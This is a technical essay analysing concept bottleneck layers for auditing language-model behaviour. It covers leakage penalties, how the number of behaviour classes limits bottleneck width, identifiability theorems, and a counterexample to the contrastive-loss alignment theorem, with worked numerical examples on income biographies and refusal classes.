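Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much nuisance information concept layers hold and what happens when training penalises it. Their data were images, so the numbers do not apply directly to language models. The Shapes3D dataset shows computer-generated objects in a coloured room, and MPI3D shows objects that vary in features such as colour, size and position along two axes. The task in both was to name the object's shape.

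The researchers divided the other features into three groups. Some served as labelled concepts, such as the object's colour and size. One feature in each dataset was irrelevant to the task, namely the orientation in Shapes3D and the vertical axis in MPI3D. The rest were relevant but missing from the list of concepts. These were the floor and wall colours in Shapes3D and the horizontal axis in MPI3D. To make these relevant, the researchers removed images until the concepts and the unlisted features together determined the shape.

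For each nuisance n, they trained one classifier to predict it from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and ẑ together. The second classifier's advantage is an estimate of the leakage. Dividing by the entropy of n gives a percentage:

leakage = I(n; ẑ | z) / H(n)

Their penalty pulls each coordinate towards a fixed value for its concept, for example +3 if a feature is present and −3 if it is absent. Any other variation in the coordinate adds to the loss.

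| | Ordinary model | Concept bottleneck | Mild penalty | Strictest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: leakage, irrelevant feature | 42.7% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shapes3D: leakage, relevant but unlisted | 45.5% | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Shapes3D: task accuracy | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D: leakage, irrelevant feature | 11.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MPI3D: leakage, relevant but unlisted | 35.0% | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% |
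| MPI3D: task accuracy | 100.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |

The first row is the most direct test of the filtering claim. Orientation was irrelevant to the shape, but the ordinary model's representation still removed 42.7% of the uncertainty about orientation. Training the coordinates to match labelled concepts halved that figure, and even the mildest penalty reduced it to zero. Task accuracy was perfect in every case, so it did not reveal these differences.

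Accuracy collapses under the strictest penalty because the coordinates can then carry only the listed concepts, which leave the shape largely undetermined even though the image shows it. Two other methods that predict from the concepts alone scored 24.2% on MPI3D, so the 24.9% reached under this penalty is about what the concepts can support. The standard concept bottleneck had reached 99.9% because its concept coordinates also carried the missing information. A fall in accuracy under a leakage penalty can therefore be a sign that the list of concepts is incomplete.

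The zero-leakage results also depend on the images being simple. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the strictest penalty reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all irrelevant information is difficult when the data vary a lot.

A penalty does not always reduce accuracy. Galliamov and colleagues added two versions of an information penalty to several types of concept bottleneck. On CUB (bird photographs), both versions improved species identification for every type tested, in one case from 64.4% to 69.1%. On AwA2 (animal photographs), one type rose from 88.0% to 88.3% with either version, while another fell from 88.4% to 87.6% with one version and 87.9% with the other. The abstract's statement that the penalised models "consistently outperform" the originals therefore fits CUB much better than AwA2. The gains on CUB are compatible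 with the losses on MPI3D, because a light penalty can prevent overfitting while a heavy one removes information that the task needs. In Almudévar and colleagues' tests on CUB, the mildest penalty raised accuracy from 77.6% to 78.3%, and the strictest reduced it to 73.5%.

Goyal and colleagues could not use Almudévar's penalty unchanged because it requires a label for every concept. They could penalise the total information in ẑ, as Li and Eisner did. They could also penalise only the information that remains once the class is known, a quantity that *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* defines for human preferences. A very strong penalty of this kind would map all prompts in a class to the same point, so ẑ would no longer encode the gender of doctors. The coordinates can represent concepts only if there is some leakage relative to the class.

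### How to test a bottleneck on a language model

The scores that Goyal and colleagues report measure how well ẑ retains and separates the true concepts, but not what else it contains. A coordinate can correlate almost perfectly with a concept and still contain irrelevant information. For example, c + n/1000 has a correlation of 0.99998 with the concept c but still stores the nuisance digit n in full. A variation this small would not mislead an auditor who reads the coordinate by eye, so a test should report both how much information ẑ holds about the nuisance and how strongly the nuisance changes ẑ.

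Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, ran a comparable test on the final outputs of vision-language models. They showed each model an image and asked whether it contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere. They then trained linear classifiers to recover details of the image from the model's internal activations and from progressively smaller sets of its next-token scores. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a classifier given only the scores for "yes" and "no" identified the object's colour 14% of the time, compared with 12% for guessing. A classifier given 30 to 40 scores reached 84%, close to the 85% from the best internal layer. With the larger sets of scores, the classifiers could also recover properties the question hadn't mentioned.

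These results offer some support for a width of two. But the two scores are linear functions of the final activation, whose weights the model learned for choosing tokens, whereas τ is a separate non-linear network. A linear classifier would also struggle to extract eight colours from two numbers even if the information were there, just as it would struggle to recover the last digit of 10c + n. The 14% may therefore underestimate how much information the scores contain.

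The biographies allow a similar test without new labels. BiasBios records each person's exact occupation, but the rule for the classes uses only the occupation level, so the difference between a doctor and a lawyer is nuisance information. A researcher could freeze the trained encoder and compute ẑ for held-out bios. One non-linear classifier would predict the exact occupation from the true gender and level, and another would also use ẑ. Suppose there were 12 equally common occupations, four in each level and equally common among men and women. Knowing the level would reduce the entropy from 3.58 bits to 2 bits. If adding ẑ reduced it further to 1.5 bits, the leakage would be 0.5 bits, or 14% of the original entropy. The same classifiers trained on g(x) would give the ceiling set by the data processing inequality, and a randomly shuffled ẑ would show how much of the apparent leakage is estimation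 error.

The true concept values for refusals are unknown, but a researcher can test the filtering by editing prompts. If a request is made longer or more formal without changing what it asks for, and the language model's refusal probability stays the same, ẑ should barely change. Comparing that change in ẑ with the change from replacing a harmful request with a harmless one of similar length and style would show how much phrasing could distort a reading of harmfulness.

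## How wide should the bottleneck be?

A small d leaves less room in ẑ for irrelevant information, but a layer with too few dimensions has to merge concepts that an auditor wants to tell apart. Goyal and colleagues set d to the number of factors they had built into their artificial data and biography labels. For refusals, where the true number of factors is unknown, they used 2. They don't explain this choice in their manuscript or report experiments with other widths. Their first theorem implies an upper limit on d that depends on the number of behaviour classes.

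### The limit set by the number of classes

Suppose training succeeds completely, so that the readout's probabilities equal the true ones for every prompt. The log-odds between any two classes must then be equal as well. With class 1 as the reference, every other class k gives one equation:

(q_k − q₁) · ẑ = (w_k − w₁) · z

Here q_k holds the readout's weights for class k and w_k the true weights. K classes give K − 1 equations.

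For the accountant in the earlier worked example, take "high-paid" as the reference. The log-odds of the other three classes against it are 1.4, −2.2 and −0.8, so the equations are

−2ẑ₁ + 2ẑ₂ = 1.4

−2ẑ₁ − 2ẑ₂ = −2.2

−4ẑ₁ = −0.8

Any two of them have the single solution ẑ = (0.2, 0.9).

In general, let Q be the matrix whose rows are the differences q_k − q₁, and let W be the matrix of the true differences w_k − w₁. The equations become Qẑ = Wz. If Q has d independent rows, they have the solution

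ẑ = (QᵀQ)⁻¹QᵀW z = Az

If the scores also include a constant for each class, the result is ẑ = Az + b, where b is a fixed vector. This is the affine map in Goyal and colleagues' Theorem 1. Q has only K − 1 rows, so it can have d independent rows only if d ≤ K − 1, which is equivalent to the manuscript's condition K > d.

The published proof omits a step. It compares scores class by class, and its b is the difference between two normalising terms, which varies from prompt to prompt. The map in the last line is therefore not affine as written, because an affine map needs the same b for every prompt. The missing step is to subtract the reference class's equation from the others. This removes the varying term, so the theorem still holds.

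A yes/no label gives one equation, which determines one direction. If the log-odds of "yes" to the salary question were 2 × occupation level + 0.5 × gender, a layer of width one could recover that sum, but training on the label could not separate occupation level from gender. With a width of two, infinitely many pairs (ẑ₁, ẑ₂) would fit each prompt equally well.

Fisher's discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating labelled groups, has the same limit. It finds directions along which the group averages are far apart compared with the spread within each group. Two averages always lie on a line, three in a plane, and K in a space of at most K − 1 dimensions, so the averages differ along at most K − 1 independent directions.

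Before the log-odds argument was applied to bottlenecks, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) used it in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* to compare two trained networks. If both networks give the same probabilities, their representations are equal up to an invertible linear map, provided that K is at least d + 1 and the class weights vary enough to span all d dimensions. They tested this on four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the last hidden layers resembled one another far more than three earlier layers did. A language model easily meets the condition on K, because its vocabulary has far more tokens than its activations have entries. A bottleneck trained on three refusal classes can meet it only if the bottleneck has at most two dimensions.

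Roeder and colleagues relate two learned representations to each other. Goyal and colleagues replace one of the two with the true concepts, so they must also assume that the class probabilities are log-linear in those concepts.

### Why more classes may not help

With K = 3 classes, the ceiling on the bottleneck's width is 2, but the classes may support only one concept. For example, let z be a single concept, and let the low, middle and high classes have scores of −2z, 1 and 2z. The low class scores highest when z is below −0.5, the high class when z is above 0.5, and the middle class in between. The log-odds against the middle class are −2z − 1 for the low class and 2z − 1 for the high class, so both depend only on z. Dividing z into ten classes instead of three would raise the ceiling to 9, but there would still be only one concept.

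The relevant width is the *effective dimension*, r, which is the number of independent directions left after subtracting the average class weight vector from each w_k. This is the rank of the centred weight matrix. We subtract the average because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Suppose the three classes have weights (−2, 1), (0, 1) and (2, 1) on two concepts. These vectors span two directions, but the second concept changes every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. After centring, the weights are (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), so r is 1.

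In the income example, the weights (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2) and (−2, 0) already average to zero and span two directions. So r is 2, although four classes allow r to be as high as 3. This is why the third equation for the accountant was the sum of the first two.

The constants for each class do not count towards r, but they affect the width a layer needs. Roeder and colleagues point out that a constant is equivalent to an extra coordinate that always equals 1. A readout without constants may therefore use one of its d dimensions for a fixed number.

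The distinction between K and r matters a lot for refusals, because all three classes are ranges of a single probability. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are a weighted sum of harmfulness and topic. The classes are then bins of that sum, so r is 1 and the labels cannot separate the two concepts. The four income classes have a similar problem when they are ranges of p(yes | x), because that probability alone determines each biography's class. The behaviour can still depend on two concepts, but the labels depend on them only through one number, so finer bins would not separate them either.

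Measuring more kinds of behaviour can raise r. The main result of Ahuja and colleagues requires each example to have as many separate labels as there are latent dimensions. An auditor could get two labels per person by asking the model about both salary and creditworthiness. If occupation and gender affect the two answers in different proportions, these yes/no labels determine two directions. For refusals, an auditor could distinguish outright refusal, a partial answer, an answer with a warning and a full answer. These four classes allow up to three directions if the concepts affect them differently.

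At the other extreme, every training example can be its own class. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves that this kind of classification recovers hidden variables up to a linear map if the vectors describing the underlying groups are numerous and spread out. With thousands of classes, the ceiling no longer matters. But the proof assumes that the group generates the hidden variables, whereas here the concepts produce the behaviour. Giving each prompt its own class would also discard the link to refusal that made the layer useful.

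### What happens when d is below r

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) analyses the cases above and below the threshold. It assumes log-linear class probabilities, an encoder that can compute any continuous function, and training that reaches the lowest possible loss.

When d is less than r, no encoder can match all the true log-odds, and the best compromise is generally a non-linear function of the concepts. An example shows how this distorts them. Let three classes have true scores of −2z₁, 2z₂ and 2z₁, so that r is 2, and give the layer a width of one with readout scores of −2ẑ, 0 and 2ẑ. For this readout, the loss on a prompt is lowest when the predicted value of p(high) − p(low) equals the true value. Solving for ẑ gives:

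| | z₁ = 1 | z₁ = 2 | z₁ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ẑ if z₂ = 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Best ẑ if z₂ = 1 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 2.02 |

In the first row, ẑ equals z₁. In the second, the same values of z₁ give lower and unevenly spaced values of ẑ, because raising z₂ makes the middle class more likely and moves ẑ towards zero. An auditor who treated ẑ as a measure of z₁ would get the wrong value for every prompt in the second row.

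Zhou and Klindt prove the general result by contradiction. They suppose that a linear encoder achieves the lowest loss. Then no small adjustment of ẑ for any prompt can improve the prediction. Because d is less than r, some change in the concepts alters the true probabilities but not the encoder's output. Along that change, the condition on ẑ can hold only if all classes have the same readout weights. Such a readout gives every class the same probability for every prompt, and it is easy to construct a better linear encoder, which contradicts the assumption.

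The proof requires concepts that vary continuously. In the biographies, gender is binary and occupation has three levels, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. The word "generically" in the theorem also excludes special cases, such as two classes with identical weights.

### What happens when d is at or above r

With enough dimensions, a perfect fit is possible. One can write the true weight matrix as the product of a readout and a linear map with r intermediate dimensions, then fill any remaining dimensions with zeros. Every best solution must match the true log-odds, and Zhou and Klindt show that it has the form

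ẑ = Az + ν(z)

ν(z) does not affect the readout, because the readout's weights cancel it for every class. The readout uses only Az, which is linear in the concepts. If d equals r, the readout uses every direction, so ν disappears. If d is larger, the loss does not restrict ν, so it can be any continuous function.

The surplus need not sit in a coordinate of its own. Suppose the true concepts are occupation level o and gender s, and n is the length of the biography. A layer of width three could output

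ẑ = (o + n, s, n)

and the readout could recover o by subtracting the third entry from the first. The predictions would be perfect, yet the coordinate that looks most like occupation level would also rise with length. Removing the parts of ẑ that the readout ignores solves this problem. Projecting each ẑ onto the space spanned by the readout's weight vectors leaves Az, although a further step still has to line up its coordinates with single concepts.

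Zhou and Klindt tested the threshold with artificial data. They fixed r at 8, used 64 classes and tried widths of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, each with ten random seeds. They compared a linear encoder with a network that had three hidden layers, under three distributions of the concepts. At widths below 8, the network always fitted the true probabilities better than the linear encoder, but its advantage shrank as the width approached 8. At 8 and 10, both encoders fitted almost perfectly.

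The loss thus falls until the width reaches r and then stays flat, so comparing losses across widths can show that a layer is wide enough but not that it is too wide. The conditions were also close to ideal, because the encoders received the concepts themselves as input and the training targets were the exact class probabilities. A real bottleneck has to extract the concepts from thousands of entangled activation entries. The researchers measured only the fit to the probabilities, so the claim that widths below 8 distort the concepts depends on the theorem.

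### Why accuracy is a poor guide

A layer can be too narrow and still classify every prompt correctly. Suppose that refusals depend on harmfulness and on whether the topic is sensitive, and that three groups of prompts have these values:

| | Harmfulness | Sensitive topic | Output of a layer of width one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Only sounds harmful | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful | 1 | 1 | 1 |

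The layer adds the two concepts and subtracts 1. With readout scores of −2ẑ, 1 and 2ẑ, each group gets the highest score for its own class, so accuracy is 100%. But the layer would map a harmful request about an innocuous topic to 0, the same value it gives harmless requests that only sound harmful. The layer has merged the two concepts, but this doesn't lower accuracy because none of the three groups contains such a request.

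Cross-entropy is more sensitive than accuracy only when the true probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the hard labels for biographies and refusals are exactly 0 or 1. Goyal and colleagues do not test the following inference from the form of the loss. If some readout gives every training prompt the highest score for its own class, multiplying all the readout's weights and constants by ever larger numbers pushes the loss towards zero. For the accountant, multiplying the scores by ten lowers the loss from 0.33 to less than one millionth. The loss can therefore approach zero for any separable arrangement of the classes, however it distorts the concepts.

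One training run might place low, medium and high occupation levels at −1, 0 and 1, and another at −1, 0 and 5. No affine map turns the first arrangement into the second, yet both allow a loss arbitrarily close to zero. Theorem 1 doesn't rule this out, because it depends on matching finite log-odds, and the log-odds aren't finite when the labels are certain. The contrastive loss and gradient descent may still favour a sensible arrangement. Theorem 1 doesn't predict that they will, but Goyal and colleagues' experiments can show whether they do.

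Probabilities very close to 0 or 1 cause nearly the same trouble. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, study pairs of models that make almost the same predictions. Earlier work had shown that two such models can have representations that no linear map brings close together, because large differences in the scores of very unlikely classes hardly change the loss. If every class has a probability of at least τ, they prove that

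(difference in scores)² ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) × (difference in predictions)

where the left side is the average squared difference and the right side measures the predictions by their KL divergence, the amount by which using one model's probabilities in place of the other's raises the cross-entropy. With τ = 0.01, a divergence of only 0.001 still allows a squared score difference of about 8.5.

Soft targets could restore the guarantee. The researcher would train the bottleneck to predict the probability of each class instead of a single class per prompt. For the biographies, the researcher would replace the fixed rule with a log-linear one whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. For refusals, the researcher could sample a hundred responses to each prompt and record how often the model refuses, answers partly, adds a warning or answers fully. Using the refusal probability as a soft yes/no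 target would avoid the arbitrary cut points, but it would identify only one direction.

Results from Nielsen and colleagues also favour a loss that matches log-odds for such targets. When they trained small models to imitate larger ones, matching the scores directly preserved concepts that a linear classifier could read, while matching the probabilities often did not. A bottleneck trained to reproduce log-odds should likewise be less prone to distortion, though log-odds estimated from a hundred samples would be noisy for rare responses.

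### How the contrastive loss fills a surplus dimension

The prediction loss does not constrain a surplus dimension, but the contrastive loss does. For each pair of classes, Goyal and colleagues' method uses a guessed change in one coordinate that separates them, and these guessed changes must together span all d dimensions. If d exceeds the number of concepts, some pair of classes must still differ along the surplus coordinate. The manuscript does not discuss this case, so this is again an inference.

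If the bottleneck in the income example has a width of three, the encoder could use one coordinate for the difference between low and medium pay, another for the difference between medium and high, and the third for gender. A linear readout can easily separate four points arranged this way, and each guessed change lies along one axis. Both losses can be very low, but the auditor would count three concepts when the example has two.

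A single concept can also split when the width is two. Suppose refusals depend only on a number s, which is about −1 for harmless prompts, 0 for those that merely sound harmful and 1 for harmful ones. An encoder with ReLU units can easily compute

ẑ₁ = max(s, 0) and ẑ₂ = min(s, 0)

The three groups then sit at (0, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 0). Neighbouring groups differ along one axis, and the two changes span the plane, so this arrangement satisfies the contrastive loss. The sum ẑ₁ + ẑ₂ equals s, so a readout that uses only the sum can match the true probabilities exactly, even with soft targets. The difference ẑ₁ − ẑ₂ equals |s| and is the unconstrained ν in Zhou and Klindt's theorem.

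One concept would therefore produce an L-shaped plot with one group at the corner, just as two would. Goyal and colleagues may be right to read the two axes as harmfulness and topic, but they set the number of axes in the experiment, so it is not evidence that refusals depend on two concepts.

### Width sweeps on language models

Other researchers have varied the width of small networks that take a language model's activations as input, though none of the experiments below uses a contrastive layer like that of Goyal and colleagues. The most thorough experiment is in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* by Hernandez and Andreas (2021). They compressed activations from ELMo and BERT, two early language models, with a linear projection to d dimensions, then trained a small non-linear network to predict a grammatical label. They tried every width from 1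 to 32, then doubled the width at each step. They chose the smallest d whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best.

Predicting one of 45 parts of speech took between 4 and 10 dimensions, depending on the model and layer, although 45 classes could take up as many as 44. Labelling the grammatical relation between two words, also with 45 classes, took between 3 and 6. In a control task, words were given arbitrary part-of-speech tags. At BERT's last layer, the real task reached 85% accuracy with 10 dimensions, while the control reached only 68% with 256. The low dimension is therefore a property of the grammatical labels rather than of activations in general.

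These widths are not estimates of r. Hernandez and Andreas put the non-linear network after the narrow point, so it could separate classes that a linear readout could not. In Goyal and colleagues' layer, the non-linear part comes first. A tolerance of five points may also hide a concept that matters for few examples, such as gender in the income example.

A result from a model trained on board-game moves matches the K − 1 limit more closely. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes probes that predict which of three states each of 64 squares is in. The probes use one vector for the square and another for its state, and the state vector needed at least two dimensions for the probes to reach 99% accuracy. Three states allow exactly two independent differences, so r appears to equal the limit here.

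*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how language models represent eleven languages, tested removing subspaces of 1 to 100 dimensions and used 10 dimensions for its other comparisons. Ten is also the largest number of independent directions in which the averages of eleven groups can differ.

A wider bottleneck can improve a probe but make the effects of removing what it finds less specific. In *H-Probes* (2026), researchers looked for tree-like structure in the activations of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and varied the number of principal components they kept (the directions along which activations vary most). The probe improved up to 50 components, but removing what it had found then disturbed the model's scores more broadly, and the researchers settled on 10.

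*The Gradient Does Not See Rank* (2026) found no link between rank and accuracy across three training runs, with different seeds, of a GPT-2 model with a matrix-shaped bottleneck trained on reasoning questions. Its theory predicts that a model whose bottleneck ends at rank 12 can be as accurate as one whose bottleneck ends at rank 4. The paper's rank is that of the matrix computed for each question, whereas r describes the class weights, but in both cases training may leave unneeded dimensions in place because removing them doesn't lower the loss.

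### A procedure for choosing d

No published rule covers this kind of layer, but the results above suggest a workable procedure:

1. Define the behaviour classes so that they differ in more than degree, and use soft targets if possible.
2. Train with the prediction loss alone at every width from 1 to K, with several seeds for each. The last width exceeds the ceiling on purpose, to show what a surplus dimension looks like.
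3. Plot the loss on held-out prompts against d, and find the smallest width at which it stops falling by more than the variation between seeds.
4. Compute the singular values of the centred readout. Each one measures how strongly the readout uses one independent direction of ẑ.
5. Compare runs with different seeds by fitting the best affine map from one run's ẑ to the other's on held-out prompts.
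6. Add the contrastive loss at the chosen width.

Leaving the contrastive loss out until the end prevents its span requirement from filling surplus dimensions during the sweep. With soft targets and enough data, the three measurements should behave as follows:

| | Held-out loss | Singular values of the centred readout | Two runs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| d below r | above its lowest level | none close to zero | may agree, with the same distortion |
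| d equal to r | at its lowest level | none close to zero | agree up to an affine map |
| d above r | at its lowest level | d − r close to zero | agree only in the directions the readout uses |

In the single-concept refusal example, a readout with weights (−2, −2), (0, 0) and (2, 2) has singular values of 4 and 0, so the second dimension is unnecessary. The income readout has two equal singular values of 2.83. Singular values depend on the scale of ẑ, because halving a coordinate and doubling its weights changes the singular values but not the predictions. Before computing them, the researcher should therefore transform the coordinates of ẑ to be uncorrelated with unit variance, and adjust the readout's weights to match.

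This check fails with hard labels. In the same example, a readout trained on one class per prompt could give the high class a large weight on ẑ₁ and the low class a large negative weight on ẑ₂. This readout would classify every prompt correctly and have two sizeable singular values, although only one concept exists.

Agreement between seeds is also weaker evidence that the concepts are right than it may seem. Roeder and colleagues' theorem implies that runs with identical predictions and sufficiently varied weights agree up to a linear map, whether or not the concepts are right. Two runs at a width below r can therefore learn the same distorted concepts. Disagreement is more informative, because it shows that the data and the loss do not determine the representation. *All or None* (2024) extends the theory to next-token predictors that give the same probabilities but have different numbers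 of dimensions, which helps when comparing runs of different widths.

A penalty on the readout can replace part of the sweep over d. Rank is a whole number, so gradient descent cannot reduce it directly. *Pareto Probing* (2020) instead uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which training can lower smoothly. Penalising the readout's nuclear norm would favour solutions that use few directions, but the penalty's strength would need tuning instead of d. The size of ẑ would also need a limit. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by enlarging ẑ and shrinking the readout's weights, without using fewer directions.

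For the refusal study, the sweep would cover widths of 1, 2 and 3. Running five seeds for each width would take about 34 hours at the reported 2.25 hours per run, and much less if the researchers stored the activations. The test set has only 225 prompts, so the standard error at 90% accuracy is two percentage points, and detecting small differences in loss would require repeated splits of the data. Because the labels come from a single probability, a width of one should reach nearly the same held-out loss as a width of two. If it does, the second coordinate is there because of the contrastive loss and the researchers' choice of d, and other evidence would be needed to show that it represents a separate concept.

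## How does each coordinate come to stand for one concept?

Even when the bottleneck has the right width and the fit is perfect, the prediction loss determines the coordinates only up to an affine map, ẑ = Az + b. The offset b shifts each coordinate's zero point, but the matrix A can mix several concepts into one coordinate. Goyal and colleagues add the contrastive loss to restrict A to reordering and rescaling the concepts.

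### Why prediction cannot separate the concepts

Suppose an encoder outputs occupation level o and gender s as its two coordinates. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives a different encoder:

ẑ₁ = (o − s)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (o + s)/√2

The male accountant from the worked example moves from (0.2, 0.9) to (−0.49, 0.78). If the readout's weights rotate by the same angle, the weights for "medium-paid man" go from (0, 2) to (−1.41, 1.41), and his score for that class is still 1.8. All other scores also stay the same, for him and everyone else. But raising ẑ₁ by one unit while holding ẑ₂ fixed now raises occupation level by 0.71 and moves gender 0.71 towards "woman", so an auditor would be wrong to read ẑ₁ as occupation level alone.

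*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves that the best-fitting readout makes the same predictions before and after any invertible linear map of a representation. The paper points out that accuracy on held-out data therefore doesn't help in choosing settings that give aligned coordinates.

### Concepts that separate two classes

Goyal and colleagues break the tie by looking at what it takes to move an example from one behaviour class to another. They assume a *high-level model*, a function that maps the true concept values to a class. In the income example, this is the table of occupation levels and genders. An *interchange intervention* copies the value of one concept from one example into another, and the high-level model gives the new class. If we copy a male lecturer's gender into the bio of a female accountant, the class changes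 from "medium-paid woman" to "medium-paid man". Copying his occupation level changes nothing, because both have medium-level jobs.

Elsewhere in interpretability, the term usually refers to an experiment on the network itself. For example, *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) copies a component's activation from a run on an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, then measures the change in the output scores. Goyal and colleagues define the term using only the table, so their definition does not require running the language model.

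A concept is the *causal differentiating concept* between classes k and l if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficient:** for some example of class k and some example of class l, copying this concept's value from the second into the first changes the class from k to l.
- **Necessary:** copying any other single concept never changes the class from k to l, whichever two examples we choose.

The four income classes form six pairs:

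| From | To | Copying occupation level | Copying gender | Differentiating concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-paid | Low-paid | works for everyone | never works | Occupation level |
| High-paid | Medium-paid man | works for men | never works | Occupation level |
| High-paid | Medium-paid woman | works for women | never works | Occupation level |
| Low-paid | Medium-paid man | works for men | never works | Occupation level |
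| Low-paid | Medium-paid woman | works for women | never works | Occupation level |
| Medium-paid man | Medium-paid woman | never works | works for everyone | Gender |

The method's central assumption is that every concept is the differentiating concept for at least one pair of classes. For gender, the only such pair is the two medium classes. If a researcher merged them, no pair would isolate gender, and the assumption would fail for that concept.

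### The contrastive loss, step by step

Goyal and colleagues infer from this assumption that some prompts in the two classes have true concepts that differ in only one entry. The contrastive loss rewards an encoder whose outputs show the same pattern. For a pair of classes k and l, the computation is:

1. Take one example x_k from class k and sample five examples from class l.
2. Guess a change δ̂ between the classes that is zero in all coordinates but one.
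3. Encode all six examples and subtract x_k's output from each of the other five.
4. Measure how far each difference departs from the guess, and keep only the smallest departure.

In symbols, with j running over the five samples:

loss(k, l) = min over j of ‖ τ(g(x_lj)) − τ(g(x_k)) − δ̂_kl ‖²

The algorithm searches over the d coordinates for the position of the nonzero entry. Suppose x_k is a female accountant with ẑ = (0.1, −0.8), the five samples are medium-paid men, and the guessed change has size 2.

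| ẑ of the sampled man | Difference from the accountant | Departure from the guess (2, 0) | Departure from the guess (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 1.0) | (0.2, 1.8) | 6.48 | 0.08 |
| (−0.2, 0.9) | (−0.3, 1.7) | 8.18 | 0.18 |
| (0.1, 1.1) | (0.0, 1.9) | 7.61 | 0.01 |
| (0.6, 0.7) | (0.5, 1.5) | 4.50 | 0.50 |
| (−0.4, 1.3) | (−0.5, 2.1) | 10.66 | 0.26 |

The smallest departure is 4.50 for a change in the first coordinate and 0.01 for a change in the second, so the search selects the second. Only the third man contributes to the loss. The others may differ from the accountant in occupation as well as gender, and taking the minimum keeps them from misdirecting the encoder's training.

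The guesses for all pairs must span the d dimensions. Otherwise the encoder could map every prompt to the same point, with every guess equal to zero, or use one coordinate for all the pairs. The manuscript states this requirement but doesn't explain how the code enforces it or how large the guesses are. Their size matters because the encoder can lower the loss by shrinking ẑ while the readout's weights grow to compensate. With men at s = 1 and women at s = −1, the encoder rotated by 45 degrees has a loss of at least 2 on the two medium classes. Shrinking ẑ to a hundredth of its size reduces the loss to 0.0002 without changing the predictions. The method therefore needs a minimum size for the guesses or some other limit on scale.

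The formula in the main text takes the minimum over examples from both classes, but the appendix describes fixing x_k and searching only among the five samples. The appendix version can penalise a correct encoder. For example, no medium-paid man differs from a female doctor in only one concept, because all of them differ from her in both gender and occupation level.

### Theorem 2 and its proof

Theorem 2 states that if the class probabilities are log-linear in the concepts and every concept separates some pair of classes, then an encoder that minimises both losses recovers the true concepts up to order and scale. The argument goes as follows:

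1. By Theorem 1, ẑ = Az + b.
2. For each concept i, there are two prompts in different classes whose true concepts differ only in i, by some amount t.
3. When the contrastive loss is zero, the encoder's outputs for the closest pair of prompts differ in only one coordinate, by some amount c.
4. If this closest pair is also the pair in step 2, then t times column i of A equals a vector with the single nonzero entry c. Column i therefore has only one nonzero entry.
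5. Repeating this for every concept gives one nonzero entry per column. Since A is invertible, no two of these entries share a row, so A only reorders and rescales.

The "if" in step 4 is the weak point, because the loss allows any pair that fits the guess. According to the published proof, a pair that differs in several true concepts would violate the necessary condition. But that condition applies to the true concepts, and neither loss imposes it on the learned coordinates.

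A counterexample shows that the gap matters. Let o and s vary continuously over the whole plane, and give each example the class with the highest score under the readout weights used earlier. An example is then "high-paid" if o exceeds the absolute value of s, and "medium-paid man" if s exceeds the absolute value of o. Occupation level separates high from low pay, and gender separates the two medium classes, as the assumption requires. Now rotate the true concepts by about 37 degrees:

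ẑ₁ = 0.8o − 0.6s and ẑ₂ = 0.6o + 0.8s

| Class | True concepts (o, s) | Rotated output (ẑ₁, ẑ₂) |
|---|---|---|
| High-paid | (0.8, −0.6) | (1, 0) |
| Low-paid | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−1, 0) |
| Medium-paid man | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Medium-paid woman | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, −1) |

The medium-paid man and woman in the table differ only in ẑ₂, although they differ in both gender and occupation level. The high-paid and low-paid examples differ only in ẑ₁, although their genders differ too. The other four pairs of classes also contain examples that differ in a single rotated coordinate. For instance, the point (1.4, 0.2) is high-paid and has the output (1, 1), which has the same second entry as the medium-paid man's output. This encoder therefore has a contrastive loss of zero and predicts exactly as well as the correct one, so Theorem 2 does not hold for continuous concepts without a further condition.

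The biographies are a better case because their concepts take only a few values. Medium-paid men and women share one occupation level, so they differ only in gender. The rotated encoder can't match any single-coordinate guess for them. If the loss covers all six pairs and ẑ is an affine function of the concepts, only the aligned encoders reach zero loss. However, the biographies' hard labels remove the guarantee that ẑ is affine.

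Goyal and colleagues also tested artificial concepts drawn from normal distributions, which are continuous. Any alignment they found there must be partly due to the details of training. Sampling only five candidates for each x_k is stricter than accepting the best pair in the whole dataset. This may favour the true axes, but the proof doesn't cover it.

### A behaviour with no differentiating concept

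Suppose a model refuses a request only if it concerns weapons and also asks for instructions, so it explains what a grenade is and gives instructions for baking bread. With two classes, refused and answered, neither concept is the differentiating one, because copying either "not about weapons" or "no instructions" into a refused request gets it answered. Each concept is sufficient for some examples, so neither is necessary.

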